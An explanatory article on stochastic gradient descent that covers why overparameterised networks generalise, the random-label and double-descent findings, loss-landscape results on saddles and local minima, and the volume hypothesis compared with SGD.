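# Why stochastic gradient descent generalises well, and whether its updates must follow the true gradient

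## Stochastic gradient descent and the question of generalisation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard procedure for training neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind image recognition and language models. It adjusts a network's many numerical weights, or parameters, in small steps so that the network's outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of training examples. The idea goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro's 1951 work on stochastic approximation. Most networks today are trained with SGD or a close relative such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

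Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent often have enough weights to memorise every training example. They still tend to predict new examples well, even though each step follows only an estimate of the direction that reduces the error fastest. Researchers disagree about why this works and how accurate the estimate has to be.

### How SGD trains a network

Training needs a measure of error. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(w) gives a number that is large when a network with weights w answers badly and close to zero when it answers well. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

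L(w) = (1/n) [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)]

A network with a million weights corresponds to one point in a space of a million dimensions, and L assigns a height to every such point, hence the common name "loss landscape". The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so a short enough step the opposite way lowers the loss. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on the whole training set before every step. SGD saves most of that work by using a small random batch of examples:

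wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Here gₜ is the average of the gradients ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ) over the examples in the batch at step t, and the learning rate η scales the length of the step. One pass through the training set is an epoch. With 50,000 training images and batches of 100, an epoch is 500 updates, which together take about as much computation as a single full-batch step.

The gradient on a batch comes from backpropagation. The computer runs the examples forward through the network and stores every layer's output. It then works backwards from the loss, applying the chain rule at each layer to find how the loss changes with that layer's output and, from this, with each of its weights. The result is exact for that batch, apart from rounding. The stored outputs take up a lot of memory. *How to guess a gradient* (Singhal, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a processor that can run a language model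 with 30 billion parameters but can train one with only 2.7 billion. This memory use is one reason people look for updates that don't need the exact gradient.

### Three ways an update is imprecise

The true gradient is ∇L, the gradient on the whole training set. A natural measure of how well an estimate g follows it is the cosine of the angle between them, the gradient alignment:

cos θ = (g · ∇L) / (‖g‖ ‖∇L‖)

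The numerator multiplies the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vector lengths ‖g‖ and ‖∇L‖ leaves a number that depends only on the angle between them. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the update goes uphill. For a very short step, the loss falls by about η ‖g‖ ‖∇L‖ cos θ, so an update with a cosine of 0.1 still lowers the loss by a tenth as much as a perfectly aligned step of the same length.

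The cosine describes one update. Over many updates, it also matters whether the errors cancel, so statisticians distinguish the bias of an estimate from its variance. Take a network with a single weight and four training examples, whose slopes are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The true gradient is their average, 4. A batch of one example gives each of these values with equal probability, so the estimate is unbiased, and its variance (the mean squared distance from its average) is 5. Batches of two different examples still average 4, but their variance is only about 1.7. Now suppose the training program caps every example's slope at 4 to prevent large steps. A batch of one then gives 1, 3, 4 or 4. The variance drops to 1.5, but the average is now 3, so the estimate has a bias of −1, which averaging over more draws would not remove.

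Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, put both errors into one formula:

g = ∇L + b + n

The term n is noise that averages to zero, and b is the bias.

Sampling noise belongs to n because SGD draws its batches at random, which makes the batch gradient right on average. Any single update can still be inaccurate. Singhal and colleagues tested an unbiased method that picks a random direction, measures the slope of the loss along it and steps accordingly. In a six-layer network, the average cosine between this method's gradient estimates and the backpropagated gradient was 0.0003, which corresponds to an angle of almost 90 degrees.

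The term b includes any systematic error in direction. Such an error arises, for example, when many machines train one network together and send only the largest entries of the gradient to reduce communication. Repeating the calculation does not recover the missing entries. Textbook convergence proofs for SGD typically assume that b is zero.

Even an exact gradient gives only the slope at the current point, and the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss is L(w) = 5w², whose slope is 10w. At w = 1, the loss is 5 and the slope is 10. With a learning rate of 0.3, the update subtracts 3 and lands at w = −2, so the loss quadruples to 20 even though the step was in the right direction. A learning rate of 0.1 would have reached the minimum in one step. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues warn that the cosine can be misleading, and they also measured how much one actual step reduced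 the loss. Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise or systematic error, but it also takes finite steps, so it can overshoot in the same way.

### The random-label experiment

The purpose of lowering a network's training loss is to make it perform well on new examples. To find out whether it does, researchers keep some examples out of training and compare the training error (the share of mistakes on the training examples) with the test error (the share of mistakes on the held-out examples). Classical statistics suggests that a model with far more parameters than training examples will have a worse test error, because it can fit the accidents of its sample along with the real pattern.

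Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this expectation fits neural networks poorly. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained several networks on it, then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser and settings. The random labels have no connection with the pictures, so no network trained on them could do better on the test set than chance, which is 10%. The results below are for training without explicit regularisation, the usual means of discouraging memorisation.

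| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

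The Inception network has about 33 weights for every training image. It memorised 50,000 meaningless labels without a mistake, and with true labels it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. The number of weights, architecture, optimiser and learning rate were the same both times, so none of these can explain the difference alone. The explanation has to involve the data and what training does with them. With true labels, the networks' test accuracy also doesn't follow their number of weights. The fully connected network has the most weights of the three and fits the training set perfectly, yet it scores 33 points below Inception on the test set, so architecture evidently matters a good deal.

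Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why SGD's good generalisation cannot be due to its reaching only a small subset of the functions a network could express, if that subset is meant to be simple in the classical sense. Training error and test error would then have to stay close together. Networks trained on random labels inevitably fail on test images, so their training error would also have been high, and it was not.

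Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise either. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping of the images, Inception reached 89.05% on the test set, about three percentage points more than without them. Regularisation made a larger difference on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, where a larger Inception network scored 77.84% with it and 59.80% without. But random guessing would score only 0.1%, so the network kept most of its ability to generalise without regularisation.

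The classical theorems remain true. They concern guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a rich class of functions can still do well on suitable data without such a guarantee. But the old explanation of success, that the class of models was simple or that the method deliberately gave up some fit for simplicity, no longer applies.

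The experiment also showed that a network can be easy to train without generalising. SGD fitted the random labels with no change to the learning rate, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reasons these networks are easy to train must differ from the reasons they generalise. Two of them, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, make a similar point in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), where they write that we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that an optimiser converges.

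### Double descent

A second surprise is that enlarging a model can reduce its test error even after it is big enough to fit every training example. The textbook curve of test error is U-shaped. As a model gains parameters, the error falls while the model is too simple for the data, then rises as it begins to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the error can then fall again, and they named the pattern double descent. In one experiment they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a model that combines N fixed random features, choosing the smallest coefficients whenever several solutions fitted equally well. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every example, and its classifications there were worthless. With more features, the error fell below the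 lowest point of the U.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same peak in convolutional networks and in transformers, the architecture of current language models. It also appeared during training, as a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again. They offer an intuitive explanation, proved only for linear models. At the peak, effectively one solution fits the training data, and making it fit a few wrong labels ruins it everywhere else. Far beyond the peak, many solutions fit, and SGD finds one that fits the wrong labels with little damage elsewhere. This does not explain why SGD selects that solution.

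The effect is strongest when some training labels are wrong, and with clean labels the peak often flattens into a plateau. Andrew Gordon Wilson stresses in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that the effect is not specific to deep networks, since linear models and random forests also show it. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), practices such as stopping training early can remove the effect, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

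### Two questions, and where they apply

These results leave two questions that are easily confused. The first is why SGD finds weights that generalise well, when many settings of the weights fit the training set and only some of them generalise. Candidate explanations include the shape of the loss landscape, the architecture, a preference built into gradient descent and the noise of small batches. The second is how far updates can stray from the true gradient before training fails to fit the data, and whether updates that stray but still fit the data lead to solutions that generalise better or worse. A training accuracy of 100% shows only that the network can fit the data, since the random-label runs reached it too.

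Both questions arose from training on small image collections for many epochs, but the largest models no longer train this way. Early large language models mostly went through their text once, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026). In a single pass every batch is new, so the loss on it measures performance on unseen text. The ratio of data to parameters also differs. From experiments with models of up to 361 million parameters, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimate that training makes the best use of computing power with about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) of fresh text per parameter, whereas the Inception network had 33 parameters per image.

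Repetition is coming back, however, because the supply of public text is growing more slowly than the demand for training data. Chai and Xiong found that a token in a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after roughly four to ten epochs, depending on how much training each parameter receives. Developers also commonly make several passes during fine-tuning, the later stage in which they adapt a language model with a smaller curated set. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites two to three epochs for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that with enough repetition of a fixed body of text, the loss on held-out text starts to rise again, which is overfitting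 in the traditional sense.

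## Why local minima rarely stop large networks

The networks in the random-label experiment fitted all or nearly all of their training examples, even though SGD uses only the slope at the current weights and could in principle get stuck. An exact gradient step leaves the weights unchanged at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby weights give a lower loss, and a global minimum if no weights anywhere do. A local minimum is bad if its loss is higher than that of the global minimum. A saddle point is a critical point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as x² − y² does at x = y = 0.

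*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces the worry about bad local minima to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert criticised researchers who treated such minima as a minor problem.

### Saddle points in high dimensions

The eigenvalues of the Hessian give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. At a local minimum, none of them can be negative. If each eigenvalue at a critical point were independently positive or negative with equal probability, a quarter of the critical points would be minima in a network with two weights. With 100 weights, the share would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, and nearly all the rest would be saddles.

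The signs of actual eigenvalues are not independent like coin flips, but *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) cites a result from statistical physics that supports the same conclusion for random functions of many variables. In such functions, critical points with higher loss have a larger share of negative eigenvalues. Critical points far above the global minimum are therefore almost always saddles, and the local minima have losses close to the lowest possible.

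A neural network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images of digits and CIFAR-10 objects. They found critical points with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as readily as to minima. The share of negative eigenvalues rose with the loss, as predicted, but the eigenvalues did not follow the predicted distribution exactly. Sun and colleagues caution that these networks were unlike today's overparameterised ones, and they leave open whether saddles or local minima cause more trouble in practice.

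A saddle usually delays gradient descent without trapping it. On x² − y² with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.2, so a run that starts at y = 0.001 reaches y = 1 in about 38 steps. If the downward curvature is a hundred times weaker, the factor is 1.002 and the run takes about 3,500 steps. On a plot of the training loss, this slow escape appears as a plateau, which is easy to mistake for a local minimum.

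### Linear networks have no bad local minima

The smallest network with two layers multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight v. If it has to turn the input 1 into the output 1, the squared loss is (vw − 1)². The gradient is zero wherever vw = 1, where the loss is zero, and at v = w = 0, where the loss is 1. The point v = w = 0 is a saddle, because the loss falls if both weights increase together from zero and rises if they move in opposite directions. The loss function is not convex (bowl-shaped), but every local minimum has zero loss.

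Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is a global minimum in linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. The proof covers networks of any depth and width with the squared loss, under mild conditions on the data. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to every convex differentiable loss if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

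Even here, gradient descent is not guaranteed to succeed. Kawaguchi also proved that networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles without any negative eigenvalue, where the curvature does not show which direction lowers the loss. Sun and colleagues give the example of (xyz − 1)², where the loss can keep falling towards 1 rather than 0 while one weight grows without limit.

Deep linear networks also have little practical use, because they can compute only linear functions. Kawaguchi extended the theorem to nonlinear networks, but only by assuming that the input doesn't affect which neurons are active, which is false for real networks.

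### Nonlinear networks can have them

Most modern networks use nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained a network with n neurons to imitate one with k ReLU neurons. The task ought to be easy, since a perfect solution exists when n = k. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each size and used exact computer arithmetic to prove that the suspected end points lay next to true local minima.

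When the learner and target networks had six neurons each, 0.3% of runs ended at a bad local minimum. This rose to 34.6% with ten neurons each and 94% with twenty. Giving the learner extra neurons helped. A 20-neuron network imitating a 19-neuron one got stuck in 49.1% of runs, and Safran and Shamir found no bad minima when the learner had at least two more neurons than the target, though they tested only up to 20 neurons. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that one or two additional neurons turn several families of these minima into saddles, from which the loss can still decrease.

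Wide networks can still have bad local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) disproves a long-accepted theorem that a network with one hidden layer has none if it has at least as many neurons as training examples. With three or more training examples, suitable target values produce bad local minima for almost every nonlinear activation function, and Sun and colleagues report that this can happen in arbitrarily wide networks. The theorem's proof established only that, after an arbitrarily small nudge, a descending path leads from any point to a global minimum. A point on a flat shelf can meet this condition and still be a local minimum, since nothing in its immediate surroundings is lower.

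A weaker result holds for wide networks. If the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, every basin in the loss (a low region with higher ground all around) contains a global minimum. Bad local minima can then exist only on flat regions with a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Sun and colleagues conjecture that training reaches such minima from very few starting points. The width condition is demanding, since CIFAR-10 would require 50,000 neurons in one layer.

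### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

Gradient descent provably reaches zero training loss in wide enough networks. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. Liu, Zhu and Belkin give a general version in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020).

Let rᵢ be the network's output on example i minus the target, and take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

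L = ½ (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

Let J be the table that lists how each of the n outputs changes with each of the p weights. By the chain rule, the gradient is Jᵀr, so its squared length is

‖∇L‖² = rᵀK r, where K = J Jᵀ

The n-by-n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j measures how strongly a gradient step on one changes the output on the other. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then

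‖∇L‖² ≥ λ ‖r‖² = 2λL

Wherever λ is positive, the gradient can therefore be zero only if the loss is zero, which rules out bad minima and saddle points. A positive λ means that small changes to the weights can adjust each output independently of the others, which requires at least as many weights as examples.

With very small steps, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the inequality also implies that the loss after time t is at most L(0)e^(−2λt). All of this requires λ to stay positive along the whole path. At random initial weights, λ is typically positive. The inequality limits the total distance the weights travel to √(2L(0)/λ), where λ is here a lower bound along the path, and this distance need not grow with the width. Within any fixed distance of the start, K changes by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. In a sufficiently wide network, the weights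 therefore reach zero loss before K can change much.

Throughout such a run, the network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the initial weights. Each weight hardly moves, but the many small changes add up to the required change in the outputs.

The widths in these proofs are unrealistic. In the results that Sun and colleagues surveyed, the number of neurons per layer had to grow at least as the square of the number of examples, and for CIFAR-10 that square is 2.5 billion. They also cite experiments in which linearised networks trained differently from ordinary ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such a theorem may explain convergence without explaining how networks learn features, the internal representations that develop as the weights change substantially. So the proofs show that nonconvexity need not stop gradient descent, but practical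 networks mostly train in a different way from the one the proofs describe.

### The solutions form a connected surface

Fitting n examples with one output each means solving n equations whose unknowns are the network's p weights. One equation in three unknowns, such as x + y + z = 1, leaves a two-dimensional plane of solutions. Each further independent equation removes one dimension, so n equations leave p − n dimensions. A network's equations are nonlinear, so the solutions form a curved set, as in the two-weight network above, where the single equation vw = 1 leaves a curve.

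Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that this count is correct for networks with smooth activation functions, though the data may need an arbitrarily small change. At a typical global minimum, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zeros, one for each direction along the surface. Cooper also proved that a solution exists, which the count alone does not guarantee, for a class of activation functions when the last hidden layer has at least n neurons. According to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), solutions should appear at much smaller widths, which is consistent with how easily ordinary networks memorise random labels.

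With several outputs per example, each output adds an equation. If the Inception network in the random-label experiment had to match ten target numbers for each of 50,000 images, there would be 500,000 equations in 1,649,402 weights. By this count, the solutions would form a surface of more than 1.1 million dimensions.

Such a surface could still consist of separate pieces. The curve vw = 1 has two, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and any path between them crosses vw = 0, where the loss is 1. Adding a second neuron removes this barrier. The loss is then zero whenever v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 1, so v₂w₂ can rise to 1 while the first neuron's weights shrink to zero. Those weights can then become negative, and v₁w₁ can return to 1 while v₂w₂ falls back to 0. The loss stays at zero throughout. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves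 a similar general result, that one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect the equivalent solutions produced by reordering the neurons of a minimal network.

Experiments on practical networks support this. Sun and colleagues describe work by Timur Garipov and others, who trained a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, from independent random starting points. The loss rose steeply on the straight lines between the resulting solutions. The researchers then joined two solutions with a curve that bends towards a third point, and used SGD to move this point to minimise the average loss along the curve. The loss along the finished curve was nearly constant. Felix Draxler and colleagues found similar paths with a different search method. Both groups found low-loss paths between the solutions they tested, which were only approximate minima, so other pairs of solutions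 may not have one.

### Global minima that generalise badly

*Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out that solutions with the same training loss can make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (1, 1) and (5, −3) both fit the example exactly, as do all the weights on the straight line between them. For the new input (1, 0), the first pair of weights gives a prediction of 1 and the second gives 5.

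Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed how much this can matter in practice. They made several copies of every training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave it a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised them as fully as it could. They then trained it from those weights on the original images with the true labels, using plain SGD. For comparison, they trained the same network on the true labels from ordinary random weights.

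On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network reached 100% training accuracy from both starting points, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and 56.0% from the random-label weights. The same pattern appeared across four architectures and four image datasets, with test accuracy falling by up to 40% on CIFAR-100 and by less for one of the architectures. Fitting the true labels took about as long from either start.

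Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques to the training on true labels: weight decay, data augmentation (here, randomly cropping and flipping the images) and momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case below.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from random-label weights |
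|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters more than researchers had assumed, because it steers the search away from bad solutions long before the network fits the data. Momentum complicates this reading, because it closed almost the whole gap by itself without penalising anything or changing the data. At the setting they used, momentum lets a steady gradient move the weights about ten times as far. Distance does seem to matter, since plain SGD moved the weights by 0.21 times their final length from the random-label start, compared with 0.95 times from random weights. It apparently stopped at the first fit it reached.

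Mini-batch noise does not move SGD away from a global minimum with exactly zero loss, because the gradient of every example there is zero, and so is every batch gradient. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports an experiment that started at such minima with poor test accuracy and maintained the noise by randomly changing labels during training, with a probability of 0.2. Test accuracy recovered to within 1% of what ordinary SGD reaches from random weights.

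The two plain SGD runs used the same network, data and loss function, so they had the same loss landscape. Its shape helps to explain why both could fit the training set, but it cannot explain why one run's solution classified 84.8% of new images correctly and the other's 56.0%. Nobody would choose the random-label start in practice, and independent runs from ordinary random weights tend to generalise about equally well.

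## How well networks generalise when weights are drawn at random

Bad global minima exist, but ordinary training seldom ends at them, possibly because they are rare. According to the volume hypothesis, weights that generalise well fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data. If so, nearly any method that fits the data should generalise, and SGD needs no special bias towards good solutions.

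Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a procedure called Guess and Check. A computer draws all of a network's weights at random, and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. The procedure uses no gradients and does not favour some solutions over others, so the share of successful draws that generalise well estimates the share of the solution space that does.

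That share depends on the prior, the distribution from which the weights are drawn. If each weight is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, "volume" has its ordinary meaning inside a high-dimensional cube. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior, "volume" means probability under that prior.

### Why random guessing can generalise

Guess and Check generalises if the prior gives a high enough probability to the target, the function that produced the labels. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) outlines the argument and traces it to earlier work by Berchenko and by Gon Buzaglo and others.

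Suppose a network with randomly drawn weights computes the target function with probability p. Finding such a network then takes 1/p draws on average. The search ends sooner if a network computing a different function fits the training data first, and that function may predict new examples badly.

Take a function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new examples. It fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Averaged over possible training sets, all the bad functions that still fit therefore have a combined prior probability of at most e^(−εn). The target always fits, and its probability is p. The chance that Guess and Check ends with a bad function is then at most

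e^(−εn) / p

This falls to a chosen level δ once the number of examples reaches

n = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

Suppose the target has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and we want 99% certainty that the solution's error is at most 10%. The formula gives (13.9 + 4.6) / 0.1, or 185 examples. If the target's probability is 2⁻⁴⁰, the expected number of guesses rises from a million to a trillion, but the number of examples needed rises only to 324. The number of weights matters only through its effect on p.

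This works only if the prior favours some functions over others. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible input patterns, and a function assigns yes or no to each. If all 2^1,048,576 such functions were equally likely, the training labels would carry no information about any other pattern, and Guess and Check would get half of the unseen patterns right. The formula would require more than seven million examples, about seven times the number of patterns.

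The same reasoning fits the random-label experiment. Under any prior, a random labelling of N patterns has an average probability of 2⁻ᴺ, so learning it requires more examples than there are patterns. A network can generalise from true labels but not from random ones because the two targets have very different probabilities under the same prior.

### Why architectures favour simple functions

A network with randomly drawn weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. Pakman and colleagues cite work by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, who found that these probabilities vary by orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the functions become more complex to describe. Researchers call this a simplicity bias of the architecture.

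Some functions fill more of the space of possible weights than others, partly because large networks have redundant neurons. A ReLU neuron with a sufficiently negative bias (a constant added to its input) outputs zero for every input in the data, so the weights leading out of it can take any value without affecting the network's output. If a small network can compute a function, a large one can compute it too, with the spare neurons switched off and many of their weights free. Functions that need fewer neurons leave more weights free and so fill more of the space.

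Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this into a theorem for ReLU networks whose weights come uniformly from a bounded interval. With continuous weights, any exact setting has zero volume, so they had to show that the weights of the small network can also vary a little without changing its output much. Suppose a network of width w and depth d approximates the target everywhere, and a computer draws a larger network of width W and depth D at random from those that fit n examples. With high probability, its error is at most of the order of

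wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors. Error here means the probability of missing the target by more than a fixed tolerance. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 200,000, whereas the large network has about 10 million weights. The bound therefore grows much more slowly than the weight count as the network widens, though it does still grow.

The theorem also covers wrong training labels, which the random network has to fit along with the right ones. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error of a network of width W cannot fall below about Wε. This guarantees little for wide networks. With 1% of the labels wrong and a width of 100, Wε is already 1, and no error probability can exceed 1. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic. They chose it to isolate the architecture's contribution, and their result does not show that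 SGD behaves the same way.

### Comparing random draws with SGD

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated how often SGD arrives at each function that fits the training set, using several standard networks and datasets. They also estimated each function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is the probability that Guess and Check would return it. The two correlated closely, and SGD mostly found a tiny fraction of the functions, those with high posterior probability. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for functions that generalise, although the choice of optimiser had smaller effects. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the method of estimating the posterior assumes infinitely wide networks.

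Guess and Check avoids this approximation because it samples the actual network. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check and Pattern Search, neither of which computes gradients, both had test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights in this comparison had made SGD generalise worse. They repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. For each method they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every image is on the right side of the boundary between the classes. The gradient is then tiny too,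 so SGD practically stops while the boundary is still close to some of the images.

From these starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and Guess and Check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the usual method of scaling the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of Guess and Check hardly changed. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number scales both of the network's outputs but does not change which is larger.

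Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These already classified every training image correctly, but SGD improved nearly all of them, and they ended up generalising as well as networks from its ordinary runs. SGD could still change them because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct output and the other grows. If networks this good filled most of the space, random draws would have found them as often as SGD did, so Peleg and Hein conclude that they occupy only a small part of it.

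Peleg and Hein also disagree with Chiang and colleagues about whether wider networks generalise better. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by a measure of the size of its weights, because scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any classification. They then compared networks with similar losses and found that, among those from Guess and Check, the wider ones generalised better. Peleg and Hein argue that dividing by this measure of weight size distorts comparisons between networks of different widths. When they instead divided by the steepest change in the output that they found at any training or test image, wider networks generalised worse than narrower ones with similar losses.

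Because the result depends heavily on the choice of normalisation, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy. They compared LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD. With Guess and Check, test accuracy was about the same at almost all widths, and the chance of fitting the training data did not change. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which places the decision boundary further from the training images in wider networks. Deeper networks generalised worse with Guess and Check, and either worse or equally well with SGD. They attribute this to the architecture but do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

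These results all come from two-class tasks with at most 32 training images. A classifier that answers at random would label all 32 images correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts, or once in 10³² with ten classes. Guess and Check therefore cannot test the hypothesis on datasets of realistic size.

### Estimating volumes with more data

Methods from statistical physics can estimate how rare a state is without waiting for it to turn up by chance. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one to a small, fully connected network that separated points arranged in spirals. Among the weight settings that fitted the training points, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks had even higher accuracy.

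In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to four tasks. They estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume, for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the states with the largest volume generally had better test performance than networks trained by SGD. According to the 2026 journal version, this advantage was larger in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

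Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained why these results contradict those of Peleg and Hein. They studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They wanted to count the networks with each combination of training and test accuracy. To make counting possible, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their base network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks.

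They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which keeps a running estimate g of the count for every combination. At each step the program flips a few weights, usually between three and nine, and calculates the new network's accuracies. It accepts the move with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio is above 1. If the new combination appears to be a thousand times as common as the old one, the program accepts about one such move in a thousand. After each step it multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a fixed factor, which makes it less likely to return there.

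Once the program has visited all combinations about equally often, it replaces the factor with its square root and continues with finer corrections. Equal visits mean that the estimates offset the real differences in how common the combinations are, so the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues limited the search to networks with at most five training errors and a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

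Among networks with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy falls so steeply on both sides of the peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near it. The accuracy at the peak is therefore the test accuracy of random sampling, which the table compares with that of gradient training for the base network.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch training |
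|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, SGD's lead over random sampling shrank from 27.4 points with 30 images to 6.7 with 600. The lead was also smaller with 600 images than with 30 for a deeper network and a wider one, and on both datasets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient training's bias towards certain solutions matters most when data are scarce, and that typical solutions perform more like SGD's as more data rule out the bad ones.

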